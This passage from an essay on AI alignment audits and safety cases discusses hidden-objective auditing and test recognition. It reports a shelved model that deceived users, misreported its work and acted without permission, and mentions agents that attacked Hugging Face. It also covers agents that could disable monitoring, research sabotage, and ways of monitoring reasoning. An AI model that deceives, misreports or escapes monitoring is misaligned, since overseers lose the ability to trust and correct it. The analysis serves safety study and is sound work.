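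Objectives that arise in ordinary training may be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers trained the models in these experiments to keep their secrets, and ordinary training might not do that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their aims in writing. A better experiment would reward a model for cheating and let its objective develop, as Qi and colleagues did with Hacker-Opus, and then ask auditors to explain its behaviour. The current success rates apply to planted behaviours, and nobody knows the rate for behaviours that were not planted.

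The same uncertainty affects companies' audits of their own products. Anthropic developed another agent to search for troubling behaviour in its Claude 4 models before release, and developers now routinely describe such alignment assessments in system cards. These assessments can find real faults, but nobody can calculate the kind of success rate that *AuditBench* reports, because there is no list of the faults they should have found.

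Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and good behaviour in a test the model has recognized is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried to make automated audits more like real work by supplying instructions, tools and code from actual products. This raised a measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8% and did not significantly change how often the models cheated. That is mildly reassuring about the earlier results, though even the improved audits were still fairly easy to distinguish from real use.

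### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and its programming product Codex with less human help. On 28 September it announced that it had cancelled the release because the model did badly in internal alignment tests.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had or hadn't done. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

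Shneiderman's second layer should produce decisions like this one. OpenAI compared the new model with the previous one, found it was worse and gave up a product shortly before its annual developer conference. When it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI had given good metrics more weight than its testers' doubts, but this time the tests measured the fault.

They could do so partly because OpenAI knew what to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a different model, built for long tasks, that failed in new ways during limited use by the company's own staff. Existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from what it had seen and restored limited access. Such tests should be good at catching a fault that returns, but they give less protection against a new one.

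The decision also gives little evidence of whether the company would withhold a model with a fault that users liked, which would be a harder test of its commitment. An assistant that misreports its work and ignores the limits of its task is a bad product, and its users would soon complain. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi notes that Sam Altman described the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users.

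Finding bad behaviour does not show what objective, if any, lies behind it. GPT-6.1 Astra might have misreported its work because training had rewarded the appearance of success, or because it kept poor track of what it had done. These causes need different fixes. OpenAI hopes to continue from the same base model with further reinforcement learning, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. The company will therefore need to know whether the new training removes the cause or only the behaviour that its tests measure.

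### From hazard analysis to safety cases

To decide whether to release a model, a company has to consider test results together with what the system can access, who checks its work and how much damage a mistake could do. Safety engineers have methods for this, and some alignment researchers have tried to adopt them.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika made an early attempt in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which applies ideas from hazard analysis to catastrophes that could threaten humanity. They use a common way of dividing up the risk of a disaster:

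risk ≈ hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In a flood, the hazard is the high water, the exposure is the number of houses in its path, and the vulnerability is how badly water damages them. A town can reduce the risk by building a dam, moving the houses or raising them on stilts. In AI, alignment research reduces the hazard, because a system with the right objective is less likely to do something dangerous. Monitoring can reduce people's exposure to the hazard, and more robust systems are less vulnerable to it.

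Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask researchers to complete a form explaining how their work would reduce catastrophic risk. They list deception and badly chosen proxies among the dangers to consider, along with social ones such as people becoming too dependent on machines. They take safety culture seriously, which puts them closer to Shneiderman than most alignment researchers are.

The formula is more useful as a reminder of where to look for risk than as a calculation, because hazard and exposure aren't always independent. Putting a house on stilts doesn't change the flood. But an AI agent with a wrong objective might acquire more access or disable its monitoring, so a larger hazard would also increase the exposure. A company therefore can't assume that halving exposure or vulnerability would make up for poor alignment.

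*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. A platform's operator has to explain to the regulator why its precautions are adequate, so the regulator doesn't have to prove the platform is dangerous.

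In a simple case, the claim might be that a bridge can safely carry lorries of up to 40 tonnes, and the evidence might be that it held 60 tonnes in a test. The argument connecting the two is that a bridge that holds 60 tonnes should hold 40 if it stays in the same condition. A rebuttal is a reason the argument might fail, such as rust. The engineers can answer it with regular inspections or by lowering the weight limit as the bridge ages.

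*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to companies that develop the most capable models. They should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (including training) as well as to deploy. This matters for agents that can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Sketches from Britain

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has helped develop outlines of safety cases. The simplest kind is an argument that a model can't cause serious harm. In a 2024 template for assessing the risk of cyberattacks, researchers divide the danger into specific scenarios, identify the skills each would need and propose tests for those skills. If a model can't do the easier tasks, it presumably can't carry out the attack either. Testers have to make a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities, or they may underestimate them.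 This argument has become less useful as models have improved, because it doesn't apply to a system that plainly has the skills.

A 2025 sketch from the institute deals with a model that is capable enough to sabotage research at an AI company, for example by inventing results. Its developers train it by debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. Ideally, a debater that hides a flaw loses because its opponent points the flaw out. The safety case then makes four claims:

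1. The model has become good at debating.
2. A model that is good at debating in this way is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while the company uses it.
4. The company's use of it can tolerate some errors.

Ordinary tests can support the first claim, and engineers can do a lot about the fourth. The second is an alignment claim, which the researchers present as an open problem. The sketch is still useful because it lets a sceptic see which part of the argument lacks evidence. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own sketches, which set out the structure of an argument. A complete case could easily run to hundreds of pages, with detailed measurements and experiments. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, and would ideally like a case to put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

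### A safety case for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants to use an AI agent to write and change the software behind an online pharmacy. It claims that the risk of exposing patients' records or changing their prescriptions over a year of use is acceptably low. A greatly simplified safety case might have four steps.

| Step | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach patients' records or the live service by itself | Security staff tried to break through the barriers and failed | They may have missed a route |
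| Reviewers catch dangerous code before the company uses it | They found 90% of the flaws planted in a trial | The agent's flaws may be harder to see |
| **The agent aims to write sound code, rather than code that merely wins approval (rests on alignment evidence)** | Audits for hidden objectives, a review of training rewards, realistic tests | Auditors miss many planted objectives, and the model may recognize tests |
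| The company can repair any damage | Staff restored the service from backups within an hour | Nobody can recall leaked records |

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes a year and one in 500 contains a dangerous flaw, or 20 a year. If reviewers catch 90% of them, two get through. The company might accept this risk, since staff can quickly repair most kinds of damage.

But in the trial, reviewers caught 90% of flaws that other people had planted. If training has taught the agent to write code that wins approval, the flaws left in its code will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. If reviewers caught only half of those, ten would get through each year instead of two, and nobody could have predicted this from the trial. The second step therefore depends on the third, though the reviewers' results don't show that.

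The company could make the case depend less on alignment. It could restrict the agent to software that doesn't handle prescriptions, or run every change against tests that the agent has never seen and that don't rely on a reviewer's judgement. But each restriction makes the agent less useful, so the company has to decide how much access the alignment evidence justifies.

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned training run partly to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI admits that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It therefore depends more on isolating models, and now thinks it should train frontier models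 without live internet access. But it expects alignment to matter more once models are in wider use, because customers want agents that can reach their files and the internet. The argument that the system is safe will then depend more on alignment, its least certain part, when a failure could affect more people.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, the day it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers should prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

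Much of the proposal concerns how a wrong objective might arise or stay hidden. Developers would check their training tasks for opportunities to cheat, penalize models that exploit them and track whether models recognize tests. They would also set thresholds at which a run must stop. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning. If they did, training might teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, making it less useful to monitors. Developers would also store agents' transcripts in a form nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

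The rest of the proposal resembles practices Shneiderman describes. Staff would record dissent and imagine in advance how the run might fail. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and any incident, and that this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

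These are good measures, and several directly address what went wrong before the attack on Hugging Face. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover only this kind of training. The company has since said that it also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, but it has not given outsiders the power to stop either step.

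On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed limits for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested tracking models' progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. This would give companies a common scale, though a model that predicts text better isn't necessarily more dangerous or harder to monitor. OpenAI also warned that people might struggle to control even a well-aligned system if it went far beyond their understanding.

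thezvi thinks the September guidelines would be a great improvement if companies fully carried them out, but doubts that they would add up to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is that the guidelines work by listing risks, which leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. The blogger also wants OpenAI to treat a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would give investigators near misses to study, and it seems an easy improvement to make.

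### When the argument becomes paperwork

A safety case can look thorough and still miss serious dangers. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an official review, concluded in 2009 that the work had been a missed opportunity to find the dangers that led to the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards it identified unresolved.

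Kroll and colleagues fear the same thing in AI. They describe much of the industry's auditing and documentation of models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", which people perform without asking how they would lead to safer outcomes. Boeing made an argument of this kind when it told regulators that the 737 MAX's new flight-control function had performed well on a military tanker. The MAX's version differed in important ways, so the tanker's record did not show that the function would work well on the MAX. An AI company could make the same mistake by presenting an audit of one version of a model as evidence about the next.

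The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them and overlook evidence that doesn't. Commercial pressure makes this worse, since the same company usually writes the safety case and profits if the case is accepted.

Defenders of safety cases can answer that these are reasons to write them differently. A company that releases a model without a written safety argument still relies on an unwritten one, which outsiders can't check for weak steps. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the kind of safety case used for the Nimrod, but make it shorter and focus it on the main dangers. He proposed the name "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

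This reply is convincing if somebody independent has the time and authority to attack the case. The developer should also say in advance what would defeat each claim. For the pharmacy's coding agent, the developer might agree to withdraw it if an audit found signs that the agent was concealing flaws, or if auditors using the same methods failed to find objectives planted in comparable models. Without a condition like the second, a company could cite a clean audit as evidence even when its auditors would have missed a hidden objective.

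Companies can also test the reviewers. Marks and colleagues gave auditors a model with a planted objective. A company could similarly give its review board a safety case for such a model, with ordinary test results that show no problems, and see whether anyone refuses to approve it.
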